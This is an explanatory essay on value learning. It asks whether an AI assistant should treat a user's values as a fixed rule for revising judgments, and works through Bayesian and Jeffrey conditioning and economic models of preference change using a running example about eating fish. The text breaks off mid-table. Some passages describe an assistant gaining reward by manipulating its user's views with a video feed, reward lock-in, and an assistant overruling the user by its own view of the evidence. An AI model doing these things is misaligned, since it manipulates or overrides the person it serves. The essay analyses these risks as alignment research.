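# Should an AI treat human values as a fixed rule for revising changing judgments?

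## The question and the ideas it depends on

Value learning is the project of building an AI that infers what people value from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal its designers wrote out in full. Because people change their minds about what is good, an AI that acts for them needs a way to handle those changes. It could serve the judgments a person holds today, or it could infer a stable rule by which the person forms new judgments from experience and reflection, and treat that rule as her values. Philosophers developed most of the relevant theory for beliefs about matters of fact, and they dispute how much of it applies to values.

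Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that plans her meals and orders her groceries. At the start of the year, she thinks eating fish is fine. In March, she reads evidence that fish feel pain and judges eating them wrong. In June, after thinking about it for a long time but learning no new facts, she judges it permissible in some cases. She then spends weeks watching a video feed full of fishing, and in September she judges it fine again. Which of these judgments should the assistant follow?

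Following Ana's current opinion may be good enough for a single grocery order, but it becomes less comfortable the longer the assistant acts on its own. Ana holds the same opinion in September as she did in January, but she reached it differently, and a good friend would probably want to know how. Her change in March seems to have come from learning something, and her change in June from thinking it over. The change in September might be a real change of heart, or it might be the effect a month of that feed would have on anyone.

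Researchers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, have begun to ask the same question in general terms. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and order fast food. They ask which of a person's changing preferences, or which combination of them, an AI should optimise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) add that some changes in a person's answers don't reflect a change of view. Ana might answer differently on an evening when she is tired, and an assistant that treated every such change as moral growth would serve her badly.

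### Why a snapshot is an awkward target

*What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) gives the case for learning values instead of writing them down. It starts from the experience that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at picking the right hypothesis out of a vast space when it has data. The AI would therefore learn a utility function (a numerical score for how good each possible course of events is) from human behaviour and then maximise it. The aim is to do better than the person would have done alone, since an AI that only imitated Ana's shopping would imitate her mistakes too.

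Shah assumes unlimited data, including observations of what a person would do in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far. A commenter on the post objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so even with such data, the observations may never add up to one complete and consistent utility function. Shah suggested starting from the person as she is now, with her real memories. But he conceded that someone who hears convincing moral argument A but not B could end up with different considered goals from someone who hears B but not A. He also thought that if different experiences do produce different values, the problem affects every scheme in which an AI optimises some expected utility.

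Most practical systems ignore the issue. Carroll and colleagues describe standard techniques as modelling human preferences with a single unchanging reward function, the score that training pushes the system to maximise, without specifying which moment's preferences it represents. Both natural choices create problems. If the assistant scores each week by the preferences Ana has that week, it can do well by making her easier to please, for example with a feed that softens her views on fish. If it instead scores every week by the preferences she had in January, maximising the score favours keeping her as she was, an effect they call reward lock-in, and the assistant gains nothing by showing her the March article.

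It is also unclear which preferences a snapshot captures. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict. Ana may crave fish while still thinking of herself as someone who doesn't eat it, and an assistant that learns from her taps on a screen will pick up the craving. Asking her directly is only a partial solution, because how she is asked affects her answer. In a classic result that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though both describe the same probabilities.

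An assistant can also influence the values it is trying to estimate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with two quantities, the user's values V and the assistant's estimate of them, M. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, while the assistant's influence moves V a fraction α of the way towards M. Suppose 0 means "eating fish is fine" and 1 means "eating fish is wrong", and Ana jumps from 0 to 1 in March and stays there despite the assistant's influence. With λ = 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 after one step and about 0.65 after ten. Throughout those steps, the assistant is pulling her back towards her old view.

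Real assistants may not pull in quite this way, but there is good evidence that AI can change people's opinions. In one experiment that Tomašev and colleagues cite, brief dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effects lasted at least two months. That result concerns beliefs, and most people would welcome it. So if anything is wrong with September, it can't be influence by itself.

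### Credences and how they change

The theory of belief change makes it possible to say more exactly what stays fixed when someone changes her mind. Its basic notion is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Write P(B) for Ana's credence in a claim B. Her conditional credence P(B|A) is her credence in B on the supposition that A is true:

P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) is above 0.

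Let A be the claim that fish feel pain, and B the claim that the fish on her plate suffered badly. Both are factual claims, so the example doesn't involve values yet. Suppose that at the start of the year P(A) = 0.3, P(B|A) = 0.9 and P(B|not-A) = 0.2. P(B|not-A) is above zero because a fish that feels no pain might still suffer from something like fear. Her credence in B is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

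Conditionalization is the standard rule for learning something with certainty. On learning E, Ana sets her new credence in each claim to her old credence in it given E:

P_new(B) = P_old(B|E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into two steps. First, the credence in every possibility that E excludes drops to zero. Then the remaining credences rise by a common factor until they sum to 1. If Ana became certain that fish feel pain, her credence in B would rise to 0.9.

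When is that the right thing to do? The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1983), in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, gave an exact answer. The new credences come from the old ones by conditionalization on E if and only if two conditions hold. The person must now be certain of E, and learning E must leave all credences conditional on E as they were. The condition on conditional credences is rigidity:

P_new(B|E) = P_old(B|E), for every claim B.

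The rule follows directly from the two conditions. If Ana is certain of E, her new credence in B equals her new credence in B given E, which by rigidity equals her old credence in B given E. So when both conditions hold, anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability before and after the change has conditionalized, whether or not she meant to. Jeffrey held that nothing justifies the rule when either condition fails.

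Evidence often doesn't make people certain, and one article about fish would hardly do so. Jeffrey gives an example, which he took from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, of a woman listening to a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound changed her credence, but she can't put it into a sentence, so she has no proposition E to conditionalize on.

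For such cases Jeffrey proposed an update that keeps rigidity and gives up certainty. Experience shifts the credence in A to some new value c, the credences conditional on A and on not-A stay put, and everything else follows:

P'(B) = cP(B|A) + (1 − c)P(B|not-A).

This is Jeffrey conditioning. If the March article raises Ana's credence that fish feel pain to c = 0.8, her new credence that the fish on her plate suffered badly is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When c = 1, Jeffrey conditioning is the same as ordinary conditionalization.

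| Possibility | Start of the year | If certain that fish feel pain | If credence in fish pain is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain; this one suffered badly | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Fish feel pain; this one did not suffer badly | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Fish feel no pain; this one suffered badly | 0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Fish feel no pain; this one did not suffer badly | 0.56 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total credence that this one suffered badly | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

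Rigidity appears in the table as constant ratios. The ratio between the two possibilities in which fish feel pain is 9 to 1 in every column.

Rigidity can also fail. Suppose that in June Ana thinks harder about what suffering involves, and her P(B|A) falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Her credence in B drops to 0.40, though she has learned no new fact and is just as confident as before that fish feel pain. Jeffrey conditioning on her old conditional credences would have left her credence in B at 0.76. The formula also doesn't supply the number c, which has to come from Ana's own response to what she read. These points fit Jeffrey's position, which Richard Bradley describes in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* as the view that probabilistic judgment is basic and that there is no ideal starting point from which a rule could generate all the rest.

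### Basic utility and desirability

So far Ana has beliefs and no wants. The basic utility of an outcome, V(w), is how much she values a fully described outcome w, before uncertainty comes in. The desirability of a claim is the expected basic utility of its being true, given her credences. Wolfgang Schwarz (2014), in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, writes it, following Jeffrey, as a weighted sum over outcomes:

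Des(X) = Σ V(w)P(w|X).

Say Ana gives a fish dinner a basic utility of +4 if the fish did not suffer badly and −5 if it did, and gives a dinner without fish 0. Deciding to eat the fish gives her no evidence about how it died, so her credence in B is the right weight. At the start of the year, the fish dinner's desirability is 0.59 × 4 − 0.41 × 5 = 0.31, slightly better than going without. After March, it is 0.24 × 4 − 0.76 × 5 = −2.84. She mildly wanted the fish before and now firmly refuses it, although her basic utilities have not changed.

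Schwarz uses "utility" in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* for everything that motivates a person, moral commitments as well as bodily cravings, so −5 can stand for a moral objection. The number is still a simplification, since finding a dinner undesirable is not quite the same as judging it wrong.

June is harder to classify, because either of two changes would bring the desirability of the fish dinner back above zero. One is a change in belief, the drop in P(B|A) described above, with basic utilities as they were. The other is a change in value. Ana might keep all her credences but come to mind the suffering of a fish less, so that the bad outcome counts −1 instead of −5. The desirability is then 0.24 × 4 − 0.76 × 1 = 0.20. Her grocery orders would look the same in both cases.

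Ana's change in September may not come from a change in belief. Dietrich and List's *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) treats each option as having many dimensions, only some of which motivate a person at a given time. Her preferences can change when different dimensions start to motivate her, even if she learns nothing new. In Ana's case, weeks of fishing videos could lead her to think more about the taste, the river and the company and less about the pain, while her credence that fish feel pain stays at 0.8.

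Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, distinguishes models of preference change by what each holds fixed. Becker's thesis, named after the economist Gary Becker, is that fixed and universal tastes are enough to explain behaviour. Classical conditioning allows only a person's information to change. Jeffrey conditioning also allows her prior beliefs to change, and what Bradley calls generalised conditioning allows her fundamental desires to change as well. Ana's change in March requires only a change in belief. If her change in June came from caring less about fish suffering, only generalised conditioning covers it. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats preference change as a matter of judgment and of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical output of intrinsic desires plus information.

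### Three views of what Ana values

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about what Ana's values are. Their disagreement depends on the idea of a revision rule, a function that takes earlier judgments and new input and returns later judgments.

On the fixed-rule view, a person's values are a stable rule for revising judgments, and only the judgments change. Ana's verdicts on fish in March, June and September are then either results of a rule that stayed the same all year or mistakes in applying it, and the assistant should serve that rule.

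On the open-revision view, rational revision must meet standards such as consistency and attention to the evidence, but it need not follow any rule the person could state in advance. Ana can reason well in June even if none of the views she held in March determined what she would conclude.

On the changing-values view, values themselves change, and someone has to judge whether each change is legitimate. The assistant might then accept the change in Ana's values in June but discount the one in September because of how each came about.

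### What "fixed rule" can mean

A fixed rule may be one that the person endorses. Ana might say that she makes up her mind about food by following the evidence about suffering wherever it leads. That is a plan, and people do not always carry out their plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for beliefs, between a norm on how one plans to change one's credences and a norm on how one actually changes them. It notes that the major arguments for conditionalization support the norm on plans. One of these is the Dutch book argument, which uses a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers have used similar bets to defend Reflection, a principle of deferring to one's own later credences.

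A fixed rule may instead be one that describes the person, whether or not she would endorse it. Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, 60 times a session over several sessions, and fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They also asked those who finished all five sessions to rank the factors and explain their strategy, so that the fitted rule could be compared with the stated one. Each fitted model maps cases to judgments at one time, whereas a full revision rule would also have to predict how a person's model changes from one session to the next.

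Such a rule risks being trivial. Jeffrey pointed out that, for a finite set of possibilities, his formula always formally applies if one divides the set finely enough. Given one fully specific possibility, every claim is either true or false, so each conditional credence is 1 or 0 both before and after the change of mind, and rigidity holds automatically. Any change of mind then fits the formula, as long as the person does not come to believe something she had ruled out. Jeffrey thought that using the formula this way amounts to starting over. A descriptive rule can count as Ana's values only if some possible sequence of Anas would have broken it.

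Finally, the rule may be one that the AI assumes. Every assistant that acts over time needs some assumption about how its user's judgments will develop. The unchanging reward function that Carroll and colleagues criticise assumes that tomorrow's judgments will equal today's. A more sophisticated designer might assume that Ana changes her mind only on evidence. An assistant built on that assumption would infer in September that she had learned something reassuring about fish, and would start ordering salmon. The rule that best predicts Ana's judgments includes the hours of fishing videos she has watched, which the rule she endorses leaves out.

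## The case that judgments change and the rule behind them does not

The boldest version of the fixed-rule claim comes from economics and concerns tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They took the title to mean that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, since both will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. The title is usually taken to mean that argument has to stop once two people turn out to want different things. On Stigler and Becker's view, when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices, incomes, skills or knowledge before concluding that tastes have changed.

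To make this work, they separated what people buy from what they ultimately want. A concert-goer wants the appreciation of music, which she produces from a ticket, some time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds the skill. Suppose a novice needs an hour to produce one unit of appreciation and a practised listener needs twenty minutes. Someone may then listen more every year because appreciation has become easier to produce, while wanting it exactly as much as she always did. Heroin works the other way round in their model, since each experience of euphoria makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a user's demand for euphoria barely falls as it becomes harder to produce, he will take more heroin over time while getting less euphoria from it.

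Ana could change her shopping in the same way. If she learns to cook lentils well, a good dinner without fish will take her less time and effort, and she will order less fish. An assistant that inferred her values from her orders would attribute to her a moral conviction she may not have.

Of the cases Stigler and Becker discuss, advertising is the closest to Ana's month of fishing videos. They argued that advertising changes what a consumer believes, correctly or incorrectly, she will get from a product, but not her tastes. On this view, the videos might have led Ana to expect more pleasure from a fish dinner, or to think that fish suffer less, without changing what she ultimately wants.

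They admitted that nobody could prove the thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by whether it gave more useful results than assuming that tastes change. That may be a good enough reason for an economist to adopt the thesis as a working assumption, but an AI acting for Ana needs it to be true of her. The fixed-rule view can, however, drop their claim that everyone's tastes are alike, because it requires only that each person's rule stays the same over time.

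### Changed beliefs, unchanged basic utilities

Two of Bradley's models of preference change, classical conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning, apply the same idea to a person's beliefs and desires. The updating rules govern only her credences, and her preferences change as a result.

The earlier fish example turned on whether one particular fish had suffered badly. A simpler version has a single uncertain claim, that fish feel pain. Say Ana gives a fish meal a basic utility of +5 if fish feel no pain and −10 if they do, and gives abstaining 0. If her credence in fish pain is p, the meal is worth

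5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p.

She eats the meal at a credence of 0.2, when it is worth +2, and refuses it at 0.6, when it is worth −4. Her judgment changes when p passes one third, but the three basic utilities stay the same.

Bayesian conditioning is enough to explain Ana's change of judgment in March. Suppose the article reports that injured fish gave up food to reach water containing a painkiller. Ana had given this result a probability of 0.6 if fish feel pain and 0.1 if they don't. Her credence that they do was 0.2, so the result's overall probability was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. The possibility that fish feel pain accounts for 0.12 of this, so her new credence is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. Had the fish ignored the painkiller, her credence would have fallen to 0.08/0.80 = 0.1 and the meal would have been worth +3.5. This is a clear example of the fixed-rule view, because anyone who knew Ana's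 credences and basic utilities in January could have worked out how her judgment would change after either result.

Ana's judgment in June doesn't fit classical conditioning, because she learned no new fact. Jeffrey conditioning can cover it, because *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* extends the method from uncertain evidence to changes in conditional belief that no factual information explains. Ana might decide on reflection that the painkiller experiment was weaker evidence than she had assumed. If her credence that fish feel pain falls to 0.3, the meal is worth +0.5, which fits reasonably well with her view in June that eating fish is permissible in some cases.

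| Month | What happened | Credence that fish feel pain | Value of the fish meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Starting point | 0.2 | +2 |
| March | Ana reads about the experiment | 0.6 | −4 |
| June | She thinks the evidence over | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| September | She has watched weeks of fishing videos | 0.2 | +2 |

With the right credences, the same basic utilities yield all four judgments. But the arithmetic doesn't show whether Ana had good reason to return to 0.2 in September. Jeffrey conditioning takes the new credence as given, so it works as well for the videos as for the experiment. Classical conditioning is stricter. Videos of pleasant fishing trips are about as likely to exist whether or not fish feel pain, so conditioning on them would have left her credence at 0.3. A defender of the fixed-rule view who wants to call the September change a mistake needs something like this stricter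 rule, but it can't account for what happened in June. Bradley's generalised conditioning doesn't help, because it gives up the claim that fundamental desires stay fixed.

### Learning about one's own values

So far, Ana has been uncertain about fish but sure of her basic utilities. Real people are often unsure what they value. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, argue that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them as they would any other belief. Their main evidence is that people, in ordinary speech, report having been mistaken about their values. People say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and found it "pretty meh", or that a goal they pursued for years was more of a social script than a value of their own.

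If people learn about their values, they must have some evidence to learn from. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this evidence is reward, meaning the brain's signals of enjoyment, disgust and so on. They give the example of a diner who tries escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, without knowing what they are. He enjoys them and concludes that they are good. When someone tells him what he is eating, he pictures the larvae squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Then he hears that they are very healthy and raises it again without feeling anything, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he considers that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which would have produced the disgust whatever his values were. So he partly restores his estimate, though he may still feel queasy.

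The last step is an example of explaining away, in which learning of one cause for an observation weakens the case for another. Suppose Ana feels disgust while cleaning a fish. Beforehand, her credence was 0.3 that her values oppose eating fish and 0.5 that she has a reflex against slimy things. Assume that these two possibilities are independent, that either would certainly cause the disgust, and that nothing else would. The probability of disgust was then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and feeling it raises her credence that her values oppose eating fish to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If she then notices that she also shudders at raw okra, and concludes that she has the reflex, her credence that her values oppose eating fish falls back to 0.3.

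Ana could reason the same way about September. Her enjoyment of the videos is some evidence that she values fishing, but the evidence weakens once she learns the feed shows her whatever keeps her watching.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument supports a distinction that the fixed-rule view depends on, between a person's values and what she currently takes them to be. It gives less support to the claim that the values stay the same. A person may revise her view of her values because she was mistaken about them or because they have changed. Even if her desires have drifted, she might look back and say that she had only thought she wanted the old thing. Wentworth and Lorell locate values in a high-level structure in the mind, distinct from what people say, choose or enjoy at a given moment, which makes it hard to check whether the structure itself has changed.

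### Inferring values from other values

Even an AI that understood every choice Ana had made would know little about the choices she had never faced. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He argues that the problem is easier than it looks because values support one another. For instance, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values more basic things, such as health.

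The inference can run in either direction. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. An observer who sees her getting the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

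V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

In its simple form, the impact of o on an outcome x is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the same quantity if o does not happen. Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it 0, and believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 0.15 to 0.05. The vaccine's impact is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would be zero and she would no longer value the vaccine, though she would dislike the flu as much as before.

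An ordinary utility function would record that Miriam values vaccination and by how much, but not why. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method of inferring a reward function from behaviour. An AI using it might conclude that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It could then keep booking injections for her after she became immune.

Knowing Ana's reasons matters most when a new product comes on the market. Suppose a shop starts selling salmon grown from cells in March, when her credence in fish pain is 0.6. Her order history contains nothing like it, and an assistant that had learned "Ana doesn't want fish" would filter it out. If the assistant knew the +5 and the −10 instead, it could estimate how likely Ana would think it is that the fillet involved any pain. If she would say 0.01, the meal is worth 5 − 15 × 0.01 = 4.85, and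 the assistant should at least mention it. But if Ana refuses fish partly because she thinks of herself as someone who doesn't eat it, she may not want the cell-grown kind either.

De Font-Reaulx goes further and rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. He cites neuroscience suggesting that the brain computes expected values on a common scale. But his argument is about how a person's values fit together, and it doesn't establish that the intrinsic values in his formula stay the same over the years, which the fixed-rule view has to assume separately.

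He also leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it is harmless. On the fixed-rule view, the smoker's wish comes from sound values and a false belief, and it would disappear if someone corrected the belief. This explains the wish but does not settle whether an AI may act on the corrected wish before the smoker shares it.

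### What an assistant would gain

The view guides an assistant in new situations and also gives it a single target over time. Scoring by Ana's basic utilities instead of a snapshot of her preferences avoids giving the assistant an incentive to make her easier to please, and it avoids locking in her January preferences.

In January, with a credence of 0.2, Ana would eat the fish, for an expected value of +2. Suppose the assistant can show her the article with the result of the painkiller experiment before she decides. There is a 0.2 probability that the result points to pain, in which case she abstains and gets 0. Otherwise, she eats a meal worth +3.5. The expected value is now 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8, so the assistant expects to gain 0.8 by informing her, even though she might give up something she currently likes.

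Suppose instead that in March, when the evidence supports a credence of 0.6, the assistant used a feed of fishing videos to lower Ana's credence to 0.2. She would order the fish and think the meal worth +2, but on the evidence it would be worth −4, compared with 0 for abstaining. An assistant scored on her own verdict would record a gain of 2, while one scored on her basic utilities would record a loss of 4. The second assistant therefore has a principled way to tell learning from corruption, and a reason not to use the feed.

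The drawback is that the assistant has to use 0.6 in the calculation when Ana now holds 0.2. It must form its own view of what the evidence supports and sometimes prefer that view to hers. If it is wrong about fish, or about what she would count as evidence, it will overrule her in the name of her own values. Some version of this risk also applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which aims at what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and to Daniel Dewey's value learner, which weighs possible utility functions by the evidence for them.

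### Whether the view forbids anything

A critic can reply that if a defender may describe outcomes as finely as she likes, some constant basic utility will fit any history. For example, Ana's basic utility for a fish meal could depend on the month, with +2 in January, −4 in March, +0.5 in June and +2 in September. This function never changes, and it matches her year without referring to pain. Different numbers would match any other year, and the function could use hours of video watched instead of months. If that counts as a fixed rule, then everybody has one, and knowing this doesn't help an assistant decide what to do in October.

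Letting desires change as well as beliefs makes it easier to fit a fixed rule to changing judgments. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, reports Bradley's result that for any two states of belief and desire, there is some way of dividing up the possibilities so that generalised conditioning leads from one state to the other. Any content the fixed-rule view has must therefore come from limits on what may vary and on how outcomes may be described.

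Stigler and Becker called their hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it only means applying standard economic logic as widely as possible, but also "a demanding challenge". They defended it by arguing that an appeal to changing tastes has "endless degrees of freedom", whereas price theory limits what an economist can say about prices and incomes. In their model, for example, a tax on a harmful addiction such as heroin barely reduces addicts' use, while a tax on a beneficial one such as music reduces it a good deal. Data could contradict that prediction, but the model also relies on a stock of "euphoric capital" that nobody observes directly. Bradley has also objected that the beliefs we must assume to keep tastes constant may be just as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace.

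In Ana's case, a better constraint is that one credence has to account for several judgments. Suppose she gives a day's angling a basic utility of +3 if fish feel no pain and −9 if they do, so that its expected utility is 3 − 12p, where p is her credence that fish feel pain. She should accept angling only when p is below 0.25, and refuse to eat fish only when p is above one third. At a credence of 0.3, she would eat fish but not go angling. No credence would lead her to go angling while refusing to eat fish. If she does that in September, something other than her credence in fish pain has changed, or the assistant had her basic utilities wrong. The assistant could also ask how she would bet on the next experiment. If her bets still imply a credence of 0.6 while she orders salmon, a change in that belief does not explain her order.

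Classical conditionalization also rules out expecting new evidence to raise or lower a judgment on average. In January, Ana gives probability 0.2 to evidence that would lead her to value the meal at −4 and 0.8 to evidence that would lead her to value it at +3.5. The average is +2, which is the value she already gives it. The same holds for any evidence she might receive. If she can foresee in August that a month of fishing videos will make her keener on fish, whatever the facts about pain, then that change won't be learning by conditionalization.

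Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, describe other things that an information-only account rules out. A person could never come to care about a possibility she had been unaware of, since the account requires her to have already given it some credence. She could not keep switching between two preferences as her surroundings change, unless the modeller adds a huge number of possible outcomes. She would also have no reason to protect herself against her own later choices. Yet someone fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects that he would prefer to drink once inside, though he would learn nothing new about wine there.

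These cases answer the charge of triviality, but they also make the strict view look false as a description of people. Dietrich and List propose a looser kind of stability, in which a person's ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed while the properties that motivate the person vary with the context. Suppose Ana ranks "tasty" above "neither tasty nor painful", and ranks that above "tasty and painful". When she has both taste and pain in mind, she prefers lentils to fish. When the videos leave only taste in her mind, she prefers fish, though her ranking hasn't changed.

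Their model can also be tested if someone commits to details in advance. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, her preferences at any moment can have at most eight levels, one for each combination of those properties. But the looser rule is less useful to the assistant. Under it, Ana's September preference for fish is a correct result of her ranking in that context, so the change no longer counts as corruption. To count it as corruption again, one has to add a standard for which properties ought to motivate her, which Dietrich and List's framework allows but doesn't supply.

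Defenders' best reply is probably to fix the description of outcomes, with Ana's help, before looking at the judgments. If the assistant asks her whether it matters that a fish dinner takes place in September, she will presumably say no, which rules out the function that varied by month. She may well say that it matters whether the fish felt pain, or whether a trawler or a neighbour caught it. The assistant can then estimate her basic utilities from her judgments between January and June and predict what she will say in September.

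If the prediction fails, the defender can admit that Ana's basic utilities have changed, which gives up the view, or say that Ana has made a mistake. The second reply is legitimate only if there is some sign of a mistake besides the failed prediction. For instance, Ana might withdraw her September judgment once she learns how the feed chose its videos. If she hears the whole story, thinks about it and still wants the fish, it is much harder to maintain that her values haven't changed since June.

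## The case for revision held to standards but not to a fixed rule

If Ana hears how the feed chose its videos, thinks it over and still wants the fish, she may simply have changed her mind, and perhaps nobody could have written a rule in January that led to that change. Richard Jeffrey thought that rational people's beliefs often change in this way. In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he calls his view of probability radical probabilism and says it grew out of an early attachment to logical positivism, the school that tried to base all knowledge on logic and observation.

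Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, explains that Jeffrey was rejecting the philosopher C. I. Lewis's view that there is "no probability without certainty", meaning that credences should change only by conditionalization on evidence that has become certain. Jeffrey conditioning dropped the requirement of certainty, but Jeffrey never meant it to be the only alternative. More radically, he also dropped rigidity as a general requirement. A person's credences must still obey the laws of probability at each moment, and over time they must not expose her to a sure loss from bets she finds acceptable. Within those limits, almost any single change is allowed, although a credence that has reached zero can't rise again. The theory so far covers only beliefs.

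### Changes that nobody can plan

Ana can plan some of her changes of mind. If a second laboratory is about to repeat the painkiller experiment, she can decide now how confident she would be after each result. But she might not know how a strong philosophical argument that pain requires a sense of self would affect her view until she had heard it and worked through it. The betting argument for rigidity assumes that a person knows in advance how she will update, so it applies to the first case but not to the second, where Ana has no plan to criticise.

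Thinking can also change a credence without new evidence. Suppose Ana wonders whether 8,051 is prime. About one in nine numbers of that size is prime, so she starts at 0.11. She finds that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it, and since nearly half of the numbers around 8,000 that pass those tests are prime, she moves to 0.49. Then she notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals 83 × 97, and her credence drops to zero. She would have been foolish to stay at 0.11 just because she had learned nothing new about the outside world.

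The standard theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics, because the laws of probability give every mathematical truth a credence of 1 from the start. Strictly speaking, Jeffrey's reasoner has the same problem. Logical induction, an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, avoids it by requiring credences to obey the laws only approximately at any given time. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, accepts radical probabilism mainly because of this kind of uncertainty, though Jeffrey seems to have reached the view for other reasons.

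Something similar may have happened in June, if Ana stayed at 0.8 that fish feel pain (A) but thought her way from 0.9 down to 0.45 that the fish on her plate suffered badly (B), given A. Bradley has a formula for the rest of the adjustment, called Adams conditioning. He describes it as the exact complement of Jeffrey conditioning, because it holds the credence in A fixed and moves a credence conditional on it. With p for the old credences and q for the new ones, the formula for any claim X is

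q(X) = p(A and B and X) × q(B|A)/p(B|A) + p(A and not-B and X) × q(not-B|A)/p(not-B|A) + p(not-A and X).

If X is B itself, this gives 0.72 × 0.45/0.9 + 0.04 = 0.40. Once Ana has 0.45, the formula gives everything else, but she had to find that number by thinking.

Bradley gives the example of a man whose friends invite him to the seaside. He likes the seaside but declines, because they will probably go sailing and he would rather stay at home than sail. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping boats ashore, and the trip begins to look attractive. But his friends have probably heard the same news and may not bother to go if they can't sail. He could end up on the beach alone, so he still stays at home. Bradley can give a formula for each step in which credences shift, but he doubts that the man could use any general rule to work out how likely his friends now are to stay away.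 The abstract of *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* therefore describes conditioning methods as tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

### The standards that remain

Even if almost any single change in belief is allowed, rationality can still constrain revision, largely through standards that apply to a whole course of belief instead of a single step. These standards are also much of the answer to critics who find it inconsistent to call probabilities subjective and yet regard some probability judgments as better than others. *Radical Probabilism Revisited* (2022) argues that this charge can be met.

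A person who doesn't revise by conditionalization must still avoid predictable drift. Her credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If Ana's credence that fish feel pain is 0.6 and she expects a month of reflection to leave it at either 0.5 or 0.8, she must think 0.5 twice as likely as 0.8. Skyrms derives this requirement from the need to avoid sure losses, without assuming any particular model of learning.

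He also points out that Jeffrey's formula doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the only credences Ana might have tomorrow are 0.7 and 0.8. She could reach either from today's 0.6 by a rigid update. But 0.6 can't be an average of 0.7 and 0.8, so she is still exposed to a sure loss.

The open-revision view therefore still gives a reason to object to the fishing videos if Ana foresees their effect. But if she doesn't foresee it, she doesn't violate the standard, so the standard protects people only from manipulation they expect.

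Beliefs must also settle down eventually. Suppose Ana's credence in some claim keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, without end. A bookmaker could exploit this as follows:

1. When her credence is below 0.4, he offers her 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. She sells, because she thinks the ticket is worth less than that.
2. When her credence is above 0.6, he offers to sell the ticket back for 60 cents. She buys, because she now thinks it is worth more.
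3. Ana is 20 cents poorer. Neither of them has a bet outstanding, so it doesn't matter whether the claim is true.
4. Her credence falls again, and the bookmaker starts over.

The same strategy works for any two levels that her credence keeps crossing, however close together they are. If there are no such levels, her credence converges on a single value.

Conditionalization doesn't always meet this standard. Suppose Ana is certain that a coin's chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 hypothesis, because heads are twice as likely on that hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads outnumber tails by d, the odds are 2^d to 1.

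| Heads minus tails | Credence that the chance of heads is 2/3 |
|---|---|
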